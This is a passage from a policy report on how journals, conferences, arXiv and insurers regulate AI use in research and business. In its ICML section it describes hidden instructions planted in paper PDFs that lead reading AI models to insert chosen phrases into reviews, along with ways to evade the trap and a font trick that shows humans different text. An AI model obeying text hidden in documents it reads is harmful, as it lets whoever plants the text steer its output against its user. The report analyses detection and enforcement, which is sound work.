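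Most journals bar AI from authorship and require researchers to declare its use. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics adopted both rules in 2023, as He and Bu recount. Journals differ more on details. Under rules that the medical journal JAMA updated in August 2026, authors may not use AI to generate references, opinion pieces or letters, and reviewers may not put a manuscript into an outside AI tool, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). The ban on AI-generated references is the easiest of these to enforce, at least when the reference is false.

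### Whether an AI can be an author

The usual reason for excluding AI as an author is that an author has to answer for the paper. A journal can ban a dishonest researcher or write to their university, but it has no way to punish a model.

Mathematicians now face this question because AI models have produced important proofs. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, reserves credit for humans. The Lorentz Center's *Leiden Declaration on AI in Mathematics traces its origins* adds that mathematicians remain responsible for the correctness, originality and interpretation of their work. The leading AI companies do not follow the declaration. Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026, in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, that OpenAI signs papers as a company and Anthropic lists its model Claude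 as the author.

OpenAI's practice makes the company answerable, since it can correct a paper and suffer if the paper is wrong, but readers do not learn which people contributed. Anthropic is more open about where the proof came from, but Claude has no career that an error could damage. The argument about responsibility is weaker in mathematics than in medicine, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every logical step, can confirm a proof whoever wrote it. The need to judge whether the idea was new and explain why the result matters is a better reason to want a human author, because a proof checker can do neither.

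The declaration carries no penalty, so it will change conduct mainly where journals make it a condition of publication. Even then, a company can bypass journals by releasing a proof on its own website. Conferences can also choose the opposite rule, as Stanford's Open Conference of AI Agents for Science does by requiring authors to list an AI as first author.

### What disclosure rules have changed

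The largest study of journal policies is He and Bu's, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2026. They collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 and found that about 70 percent had one:

| Policy | Journals |
|---|---|
| AI permitted, with disclosure | 3,556 |
| No policy found | 1,529 |
| AI prohibited | 27 |
| AI permitted, no disclosure needed | 2 |

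They then estimated how much AI-generated text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their statistical method measures large groups of papers, not individual ones. AI-assisted writing rose steeply from 2023, at about the same rate in journals with and without a policy. Three other detection methods showed the same pattern.

He and Bu conclude that the policies largely failed to promote transparency or restrain AI use. Restraint is a harsh standard for them, because only 27 of the journals banned AI, and 96.8 percent of those that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing. He and Bu accept that the policies may never have been meant to prevent AI use.

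The researchers also acknowledge other limits to the comparison. Besides lacking adoption dates, they sorted journals only into those with and without a policy, which could hide an effect of strict rules. Their method cannot tell a paragraph polished with AI from one generated by it. Authors often write a paper before they know which journal will take it, so the rules of some journals may influence papers that end up in others.

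The figures on disclosure are more damaging. He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, about 0.1 percent, disclosed AI help with writing. The rate rose from 0.01 percent in early 2023 to 0.43 percent in the first quarter of 2025, when about 40 papers still showed signs of AI use for each one that disclosed it. Two-thirds of the 76 appeared in journals with a policy, roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference, since about 70 percent of all the journals had one. However, the search covered the methods and acknowledgments sections and may have missed declarations that some journals put in a separate section before the references.

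#### Disclosure at submission

Editors receive more disclosures of AI use than readers see. BMJ Group began requiring authors to disclose AI use in April 2024, and AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues counted the declarations over the following months in *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues did the same for the JAMA Network, whose journals ask every author about AI, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of published articles in one of those journals, *JAMA Network Open*, for such disclosures in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*.

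| Study | Papers | Share disclosing AI use |
|---|---|---|
| He and Bu, published since 2023 | 75,172 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues, published January 2022 to March 2025 | 7,251 | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues, submitted September 2023 to May 2025 | 82,829 | 2.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues, submitted April to November 2024 | 25,114 | 5.7% |

Authors declared AI use in 4.1 percent of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*, about 20 times the share of its published articles that disclosed it. The two figures cover different periods, and the first also includes uses such as data analysis. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that asking authors directly on a form reveals more AI use than searching published papers for disclosures.

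The true rate of AI use is clearly much higher than 5.7 percent, but how much higher is uncertain. AlFayyad and colleagues compare their figure with surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers reported using AI. Those surveys ask about research in general, and a researcher who uses AI may not use it on every paper.

In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran an AI-text detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). It flagged 23 percent of the abstracts from 2024 (2,749 of 11,959). It flagged only 0.22 percent of abstracts submitted before ChatGPT existed, so false positives explain very little of the 2024 total. Fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use although the publisher required it, according to a *Nature* article quoted in Price's *AI Tool Detects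 LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (2025).

#### Why authors stay silent

Avi Staiman reports in The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, that researchers mainly fear an editor or reviewer will hold AI use against them. Staiman has trained more than 30,000 researchers in using AI, but he also owns a company that edits researchers' papers. Some researchers do not know which uses of AI they should report. One early-career researcher reports only the tasks he could not have done without it. Others know that nobody checks. Staiman's company now receives many requests to remove the signs of AI from a text.

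The fear may be justified. Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were considerably more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI-generated text. Those papers may have been weaker, since the editors did not necessarily know about the AI. The burden also falls more heavily on authors at institutions outside English-speaking countries, who were more than twice as likely to use AI.

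Authors who disclose AI use thus face the same problem as Linux contributors who tagged their patches. In *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, takes a harder line and calls the failure to disclose a lie. He wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody can say where light editing ends. That would make the rule clearer, but if almost every author had to tick the same box, editors would learn little from it.

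Disclosure is far more common in mathematics, where about half of new papers disclosed AI contributions by late November 2026, according to the Quanta article. One likely reason is that mathematicians find a model's help with a proof interesting, while readers are suspicious of its help with prose. To get honest answers, a journal could tell authors which uses it considers harmless and keep their disclosures from reviewers.

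### How ICML caught reviewers

Rules for reviewers have the same weakness when nobody enforces them. The AACR's journals banned AI from peer review in late 2023. Detections of AI text in reviewers' comments fell from 46 to 34 in the quarter after the ban, then resumed their rise. Drivers responded in much the same way to the publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Evanko and Di Natale describe the fall in detections as more than 50 percent, but a fall from 46 to 34 is 26 percent. By 2024 the detector was flagging 4.8 percent of reviewers' comments.

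The machine learning conference ICML enforced its 2026 rule much more actively. It set out two policies in advance and assigned one to each reviewer. Policy A prohibited any use of AI models. Policy B allowed reviewers to use a model to understand the paper and polish the review, but not to judge the paper. Authors could insist on Policy A for their submissions. Reviewers stated a preference, and nobody who strongly preferred B had to follow A, so everyone under Policy A had accepted it.

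ICML then hid an instruction in each paper's PDF where a model would read it but a human would not see it. The instruction told the model to include two phrases in its review. ICML drew the phrases at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*).

#### The chance of a false match

A dictionary of 170,000 phrases contains 170,000 × 169,999 / 2 pairs, or about 14.4 billion, so the chance that ICML drew any given pair is about 1 in 14.4 billion. If a long review written by a human happened to contain ten of the phrases, it would contain 45 pairs, and the chance that one of them was the pair ICML drew would be 45 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 320 million.

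ICML received roughly 80,000 reviews. If every review contained ten dictionary phrases, the chance of at least one false match would be about 1 in 4,000. ICML's chairs estimated the chance at 1 in 10,000 for the reviews under Policy A.

The size of the dictionary matters because a conference checks so many reviews. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, developed the method that ICML adapted. One of their simpler versions tells the model to open its review with one of 1,200 standard phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". If organisers checked 10,000 human-written reviews for that opening, they could falsely accuse up to eight people.

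This method has an important advantage over detectors that judge style. Because the organisers choose the phrases at random, reviewers who write in a second language, or who happen to write like a model, are no more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. A reviewer who finds the hidden instruction and mentions it in the review could still be wrongly flagged, so a person read every flagged review before ICML acted.

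#### Who was caught

ICML detected AI use in 795 reviews, about 1 percent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. It deleted those reviews and removed 51 of the reviewers from the pool because more than half of their reviews had been flagged. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had been required to review in return for submitting papers. ICML rejected their 497 submissions, about 2 percent of all the papers it had received.

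The true number of violations was almost certainly higher. Models do not always follow the hidden instruction, although most did so over 80 percent of the time in ICML's tests. If the rate was 80 percent and every offender copied the model's answer unchanged, about 1,000 reviews broke the rule. But reviewers could delete the phrases, rewrite the text, or remove the instruction before giving the paper to a model, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. The method mostly caught people who pasted in the PDF and copied the result. ICML also took no action against reviewers under Policy B. Saha and colleagues had shown how often detectors confuse polished reviews with generated ones, and hidden phrases cannot distinguish them either.

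The penalty was heavy compared with the gain. If using a model saves a reviewer five hours and having a paper rejected is equivalent to losing 100, the rule deters anyone who thinks the chance of being caught is above 5 percent. But the rejection also punished co-authors who may have known nothing about the review, while the 108 offenders without a paper at stake lost only their reviews. Under its *Peer-review Ethics*, ICML may also give other conferences and journals the names of people who broke its rules, a sanction that would apply to those 108 as well.

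The same document forbids authors from hiding instructions in their papers, and ICML can reject all of an offender's submissions. The organisers also hid instructions in papers, but they did so to enforce a rule that reviewers had agreed to, which is easier to defend than an author's attempt to obtain a good review. The method will probably catch fewer people next time, as reviewers learn to search PDFs for hidden text. Rao and colleagues have a countermeasure, a font that displays one sentence to a human while the file contains another.

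### AI-written papers at ICLR and NeurIPS

Conferences cannot hide instructions in papers that authors write, so they need other evidence of AI use. ICLR, another machine learning conference, required authors at its 2026 meeting to disclose AI use and rejected papers whose authors used it extensively without saying so. ICLR used detectors only to choose papers for closer review. Organisers acted when a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference. This protects innocent authors but misses undisclosed AI use by authors who check their references.

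NeurIPS relied much more on a detector in its 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. The track allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar minor changes, and authors had to state how they had used it. According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs ran the detector Pangram on 969 submissions. Pangram divides a paper into passages and labels each one, so a score of 90 percent means it flagged 90 percent of the passages.

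At the standard passage length of 250 to 350 words, 42.7 percent of papers scored 90 percent or more. The chairs worried that a few AI-written sentences might be enough to flag a long passage, and switched to passages of about 100 words. The share fell to 12.7 percent. They rejected 178 papers, or 18.4 percent, for one of these reasons:

| Score | Other evidence | Papers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 |
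| 80% or more | The author submitted several papers alone, or a co-author had another paper rejected | 79 |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI, or did not declare it | 22 |

Another 123 papers scored between 80 and 90 percent, with no other evidence against them. Their authors could save them by supplying a document history showing that the argument existed before the AI edited it and that people had checked the result.

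The chairs did some of the testing that anyone who uses a detector should do. They ran Pangram on 159 papers that predate ChatGPT, from a 2022 conference on a similar subject, and none scored as high as 50 percent. This is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.9 percent. They also tested 12 kinds of AI editing, using only ten text samples, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted kinds. The weakest part of the procedure is that there was normally no appeal for the 178 papers, although a document history could have cleared an innocent author there too.

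The last row of the table is the most useful to someone drafting rules. A paper with an honest declaration could score up to 80 percent without being rejected, while a false or missing declaration lowered the limit to 50 percent. Few disclosure rules give authors this kind of reason to be truthful.

There is no sign that the rule reduced AI writing. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of position papers that scored 50 percent or more rose 42 points, from 28.5 to 70.5 percent. In a NeurIPS track for datasets and evaluations, which this rule did not cover, the share rose 38 points, from 5.6 to 43.7 percent, though the two tracks attract different kinds of paper. Because authors in 2026 did not yet know that the chairs would enforce the rule so strictly, the 2027 figures would be a better test of deterrence.

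### The one-year ban at arXiv

Most papers in physics, mathematics and computer science appear first on arXiv, a server that hosts papers before peer review. Its volunteer moderators check submissions but do not review them in depth. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and a model's leftover comments, such as a reminder to replace illustrative data with real numbers. After the ban, arXiv will take these authors' papers only once a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them.

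The rule is well drafted because, like the Nebraska ruling on false citations, it requires proof only that nobody checked the paper, not that an author used AI. CERN Courier (2026) reports that arXiv uses a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told the magazine that authors can normally post freely again after about three peer-reviewed papers.

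In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, Jim Miller, an economist at Smith College, compares the offence to speeding and says it should not bring "the death penalty". A year is a long time in a field that circulates its work mainly through arXiv. But an invented reference means that none of the authors looked it up, so it is reasonable to doubt the rest of the paper.

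Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, makes a more serious objection in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). He cites an estimate that authors will post thousands of papers with invented references on arXiv every year, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If they pursue only a few, authors have little reason to fear the rule. If there were 3,000 cases a year and each took two hours, the work would take 6,000 hours, or three to four full-time employees. That load would be heavy but not impossible for a non-profit service, particularly if software finds the false references.

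Nobody outside arXiv can tell how far it has got in enforcing its rules. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026), citing *Nature*, reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but it did not give the number of authors. arXiv does not appear to have published one since. Publishing a regular count would take little effort and would show authors the risk of a ban, which they now have to guess.

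#### Limiting the number of papers

The ban is one of several rules that arXiv has used to protect its moderators. In late 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because so many were AI-written. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) found that AI-written text was indeed more common in review papers, but that there were almost six times as many AI-written papers of other kinds, which the rule did not cover. The rule could also halve the computers and society section.

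On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a month. Boboris (2026) calls the limit a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Submissions had doubled in two years to 40,363 in September, and brought almost 9,000 support requests that month. Like GitHub's cap on pull requests, the limit can be enforced without judging who used AI. It also delays good work, and a group of co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit.

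arXiv received 42,000 new papers in October, as Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports. October has one more day than September, though, and the daily average barely changed, from about 1,345 to about 1,355. After growth from about 30,000 papers a month between March and July, that may mean the cap is working, or that the autumn surge has levelled off. One month is too little to tell.

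### Answers to the five questions

1. The rules bind people who want to publish in a particular place. A rejected author can usually go elsewhere at the cost of some months, but someone who loses access to arXiv has no close substitute in some fields. AI companies that publish their own proofs need none of these venues.

2. Editors can see invented references and leftover comments from a model. Hidden phrases expose careless reviewers. Nobody can reliably see whether a careful author has told the truth about using AI, and most journals do not check.

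3. Conferences impose real penalties, including 497 rejected papers at ICML and at least 178 in one track of NeurIPS. Journals rarely seem to punish an author for failing to disclose AI use. The number of bans at arXiv is unknown.

4. Authors can appeal against a ban at arXiv. NeurIPS let the authors of 123 papers defend themselves but normally refused the other 178. At ICML a person checked every case, though the chairs' account mentions no appeal.

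5. Disclosure has increased from almost nothing, but there is no good evidence that journal policies caused the increase or changed how much authors use AI. A publisher could find out by experiment. BMJ Group, for example, could pick half of its 49 journals at random and have them promise authors that editors will see a declaration only after deciding on the paper. If disclosures rose in those journals while a detector found similar amounts of AI text in both halves, the promise would have made authors more honest.

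## Using insurance to shape how AI is built and used

Insurers have a direct interest in how their customers use AI because they pay when something goes wrong. They can also leave a business to pay for its own mistakes, whereas a journal's main penalty is to refuse a paper.

### Four ways to make a rule

An insurer can refuse to cover a business at all, exclude one kind of loss, require precautions as a condition of cover, or charge less to customers who take them.

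Refusing insurance has the most effect where nobody can operate without it. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of Iranian oil. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, and most of the world's tankers stopped carrying Iranian crude. Few uses of AI depend on insurance so directly, although many businesses refuse to deal with suppliers who cannot prove they are insured.

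If a policy excludes an activity, the business can continue it but must pay for any losses itself. A condition works more like the other private rules in this report. Cyber insurers, for example, often require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password), and an insurer may refuse a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. A discount leaves the choice to the customer, as when fire insurers charged less to insure safer buildings.

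### What a precaution is worth

Insurance can also create moral hazard, which Trout (2025) defines in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* as the weaker incentive to take care once an insurer has taken over the risk.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent place orders, and the agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. The average loss is $100,000 a year. A control that halves the chance, such as having a person approve large orders, saves an average of $50,000 a year. If the control costs $30,000 a year, an uninsured company that could afford the loss would gain $20,000 a year by adopting it.

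If the company buys full cover at a fixed premium, it no longer has that reason to adopt the control, because it would pay the $30,000 and the insurer would save the $50,000. The company will adopt the control only if the insurer can verify it and takes more than $30,000 off the premium. If verification costs more than $20,000 a year, no discount can leave both sides better off.

The insurer could instead set a deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. This needs no verification, but the deductible would have to exceed $3 million before the control paid for itself, leaving the customer with most of the risk it wanted to insure.

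The insurer also has to know that the control halves the chance of a loss. If 500 customers use the control and 500 don't, the insurer would expect five losses a year in the first group and ten in the second. Chance alone often produces a gap of that size, so the insurer would need about five years of claims to be reasonably confident that the control reduces losses, and by then its customers would be using different models.

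Insurers have little data of this kind. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association surveyed 144 people in the London insurance market and found that most judged AI risk by opinion rather than data. CSIS adds that losses vary too much to give a useful average, from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada lost over its chatbot's error to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But chatbot errors and copyright disputes are different risks, and an insurer can price them separately. Sharkey and Abraham (2025), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend dividing AI liability into categories for this reason.

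### The standard exclusions

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, ISO has offered three optional amendments that exclude generative AI from coverage. They apply to commercial general liability insurance, the basic policy that pays when a business injures someone or damages their property, and to the related cover for products and finished work.

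| Form | Cover it amends | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some copyright infringement in advertisements. Under CG 40 48, a shop would lose cover for a claim that an AI-written advertisement defamed a competitor, but would keep cover for a claim that AI-written safety advice injured a customer. Under CG 40 47, it would lose cover for both claims.

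Verisk's general liability exclusions define generative AI as a model trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide from the Big "I", an insurance agents' association. The word "responses" might cover software that few people would call generative.

American courts usually read "arising out of" broadly, so some causal connection is enough. Suppose a builder asks a chatbot how much weight a scaffold can bear, doesn't check the answer, and the scaffold collapses and injures people. The builder was careless, but the insurer can still argue that the injuries arose out of generative AI. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) read such wording as removing coverage for every AI loss it captures, even one the policy would otherwise have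 paid.

Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that there was still no leading case on AI exclusions. Trout notes that courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favour. That rule would probably help customers more in disputes over the new definition of generative AI than in disputes over the phrase "arising out of", which courts have interpreted many times.

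The insurer W.R. Berkley wrote a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI by anyone, and to a customer's failure to recognise AI content that came from somebody else. As CSIS points out, a customer could lose cover merely because the person suing alleged that AI was involved. A business can't prevent such an allegation by taking precautions, so this wording gives it no reason to use AI more carefully.

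### How many policies exclude AI

Insurers have shown interest in the exclusions, but there is less evidence that they use them. Before the forms came out, a co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI cover, predicted that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the forms, later told Insurance Journal that he did not know how many had. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, mostly the ISO forms, and that state regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by April.

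Approval allows an insurer to use an AI exclusion but does not require it to. AIG obtained approval but told regulators that it had no current plans to use its exclusion. In August, Rosanes (2026) reported in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* that 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions were in force. A record may not correspond to one policy, but even several thousand policies would be few in a country with about six million employers. Insurers also have a reason to hesitate, because a customer who loses AI cover may switch to a competitor at renewal.

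Insurers also restrict AI cover in ways that a count of exclusions misses. The law firm Fenwick warns that they are narrowing cover through revised definitions and questions on application forms. CSIS describes caps that limit payment for AI losses to a small part of a policy's total.

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry seems to fall under policies that do not mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies. AIUC sells AI insurance, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some people in the industry call such warnings overblown and a way to sell new products.

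Silent cover creates the most moral hazard, because the insurer takes on the risk without pricing it or asking about precautions. An exclusion leaves the risk with the company, so in the earlier example, a company that knew it had no cover would adopt the $30,000 control. But a small firm with only $500,000 to lose would gain $5,000 a year from the control, so it would probably skip it, and the victims of a $5 million accident would go mostly unpaid.

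CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the United States and argues that many businesses will treat an uninsurable activity as forbidden. This is a forecast, since the paper also accepts that most current policies cover AI. It may come true for hospitals or banks, but a small marketing agency is more likely to keep using AI uninsured, perhaps without noticing that its policy excludes AI.

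### Policies that cover AI losses

A few companies now sell cover specifically for AI. They differ mainly in what they check:

| Provider | What the policy covers | What the provider checks |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model that performs below an agreed level | The model's accuracy or error rate in one defined use |
| Armilla | Underperformance, false output and regulatory violations | The model's quality, through continuing assessments |
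| AIUC | Losses from AI agents | Certification to its AIUC-1 standard, with outside tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over generative AI | Litigation data, with no invasive audits |

Munich Re has sold aiSure, which insures against AI failures, since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree in advance what counts as failure, so neither has to prove that somebody was negligent. The insurer can test the model before setting a price and measure it again afterwards. This works much better for a model that screens mortgages, where accuracy is fairly easy to define, than for a general chatbot.

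AIUC certifies an AI agent before insuring it. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* reports that the process runs an agent through thousands of simulated attacks. The first public customer was ElevenLabs, which generates artificial voices. AIUC wrote the standard and profits when more companies qualify, but the insurer Beazley issues the policies and so has a strong reason to check that the certification is reliable. The quarterly tests are more demanding than an annual questionnaire, though a company could still change its model the day after passing one.

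Testudo advertises that customers face no invasive audits. That should attract customers, but it means Testudo knows less about what they do and is less able to reward them for being careful. Testudo also excludes businesses that develop or customise models, even though their decisions affect safety most.

Other insurers are adding AI to ordinary policies. CFC wrote explicit AI cover into seven product lines in June 2026, and Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their use of AI. AXA XL has covered some generative AI losses since October 2024, but only for companies that build or run their own models, not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An insurer can examine a model that its customer controls, but an ordinary chatbot user knows little about the model behind it.

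These policies are still small. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, more than 90 percent of 600 corporate insurance buyers saw a need for generative AI cover, and two-thirds said they would pay more for it. This suggests strong demand, but respondents were not committing to buy, and they may be less interested in a policy that comes with quarterly tests.

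Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found that insurers increasingly specialise in particular risks. They relied on insurers' public statements, which may describe more generous coverage than the contracts provide.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic can buy

According to CSIS, the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That is a fifth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in its copyright settlement, which came out of Anthropic's own funds. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive can help a company set aside money for future losses, but it is a weak check on the parent because the parent owns it.

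Insurers limit this cover partly because one mistake by a model's developer could cause losses for many customers at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 losses a year, totaling $100 million, and will rarely have more than 35. If the losses would instead all come from a single defect in a model that every customer uses, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer has a 2 percent chance of losing $5 billion in one year, which few insurers could survive.

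Trout estimates that even a very large company cannot buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. So insurers have the least influence over the catastrophic risks that worry safety researchers most. A company that can pay $1.5 billion itself is also unlikely to change how it trains a model to keep a $300 million policy.

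The developers pass much of the remaining risk to their customers. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid over the previous 12 months, although OpenAI protects customers against intellectual property claims. A hospital that relies on an OpenAI model therefore needs its own insurance, and its insurer has to assess a model that neither the insurer nor the hospital built.

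### The evidence from cyber insurance

Insurers have tried to make a new technology safer before. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand cyber insurance, hoping that insurers would identify which defences worked and reward companies for adopting them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) conclude in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* that insurers mostly did not do this, and expect the same with AI.

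Companies rarely had to report cyberattacks other than breaches of personal data, so cyber insurers could not count them. Attackers kept changing their methods, and a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers. Insurers relied on questionnaires, but a company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication even if some of its old accounts lacked it. Most insurers therefore based premiums on revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to invest in security.

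The Institute for Law and AI published both sides of the argument. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff predict that brokers and customers will press insurers to keep checks light. Testudo's promise of no invasive audits fits that prediction. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and may become frequent enough to model.

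Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for AIUC, though he did the research before joining. He points out that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some defences to require, including multi-factor authentication. He also argues that cyber insurance has been profitable. In 2017 insurers paid out only 32.4 percent of premiums in claims, although the NotPetya attack that year cost them about $3 billion.

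Schwarcz and Wolff accept that crude prices can keep insurers solvent, so profit does not settle the dispute. They object that a careful company and a careless one of the same size pay the same premium. By Trout's own benchmark, payouts below 40 percent of premiums suggest that premiums were too high, so a figure of 32.4 percent is poor evidence of accurate pricing. Trout attributes the later surge in claims to the pandemic, but the pandemic explains less of it if, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the surge began in 2019.

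Trout's better argument is that even crude premiums give a company a reason to expand more slowly if they rise with the scale of its AI use. But such premiums give the company in the earlier example no reason to adopt the control, and they make careful companies pay for careless ones.

The requirement for multi-factor authentication is the best example of insurers acting as rule makers. Tech Policy Press credits their caution with making it standard, but regulators and software companies were also promoting it, so how much insurers contributed is unknown. Car insurance offers more direct evidence. Trout cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. They were already safer than average and became 30 percent safer still. This supports the idea that people behave more safely when insurers monitor them and reward them for it. Insurers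 could use an AI agent's logs in the same way, if companies were willing to share them.

Both sides agree that insurance can reduce a customer's legal liability without making anyone safer. After some cyberattacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because a written report could become evidence of negligence. The customer then learned less about how to prevent the next attack. The same could happen if a company avoided recording its AI agent's mistakes.

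Trout is more hopeful about rare disasters. He says that nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while a government report estimated one per 20,000. He adds that AI systems are cheaper to test than reactors. However, a reactor's design changes slowly, while an AI developer can replace a model within months. He proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which would have the money and the motive to study disasters before they happen. If joining were voluntary, the developers most inclined to take risks would be the least likely to join.

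CSIS accepts Schwarcz and Wolff's account of cyber insurance but draws a different conclusion. It argues that cyber insurers had neither reliable checks nor shared records of incidents, and that governments should help build both for AI now. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the CSIS paper and developed the scheme of licensed verifiers that the paper recommends, so that recommendation warrants some caution. The case for recording incidents is stronger because Schwarcz and Wolff, who doubt that insurers can regulate AI, also support it.

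Sharkey and Abraham expect the market to supply AI insurance, as it has for other new kinds of liability. They may well be right, but a large market for AI insurance could still do little for safety, as Schwarcz and Wolff argue cyber insurance did. On the present evidence, insurers are most likely to change their customers' conduct where they can test a particular system for a particular failure, as Munich Re does, and least likely where they rely on a form the customer fills in.

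### Answers to the five questions

1. An insurer's rules bind its customers. Exit is easy while other insurers cover AI silently, and hard for a business that has to show proof of insurance to win contracts. The richest developers can insure themselves.

2. Insurers that rely on questionnaires usually discover a breach only after a loss. Providers that test the system can find problems earlier, but only in the version they test.

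3. The insurer can raise the price, decline to renew or refuse a claim. Refusing a claim is a severe sanction, but a rare one. If the company in the example falsely said that it had the control, and the insurer would discover this in a quarter of claims, the expected penalty would be 2 percent × 25 percent × $5 million, or $25,000 a year. That is less than the $30,000 it saved, so lying would pay.

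4. A customer can sue over a rejected claim and benefit from the courts' habit of reading unclear wording against insurers, but a small business may not be able to afford the wait. A business that cannot get cover in the first place generally has no appeal except to try another insurer.

5. There is no good evidence yet that insurance has changed how companies build or use AI. An insurer could find out by offering a discount for a verified control to a random half of its customers. Claims would be too rare to show a difference quickly, so it should run the same simulated attacks on both groups' systems a year later and compare how many succeed.

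## Getting a private rule recognised by state law

The state can extend a private rule to people beyond its maker's reach, or give people who follow it an advantage in court. There are four main routes:

| Route | Steps | What the rule gains | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption | A private body drafts a text, and a government enacts it or refers to it in a law | Public enforcement | The drafters lose some control, and the law falls behind newer editions |
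| Safe harbour | A statute names a framework, and a company follows it and keeps proof | A defence against some penalties | The company pays to comply, and a later legislature can remove the defence |
| Standard of care | Somebody sues for negligence and offers the rule as evidence | Influence on the verdict | Nobody knows in advance how much weight a court will give it |
| Licensed private regulator | A government licenses private bodies, and companies choose one | Power to grant or refuse certification | The government has to supervise the regulators |

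### How building codes become law

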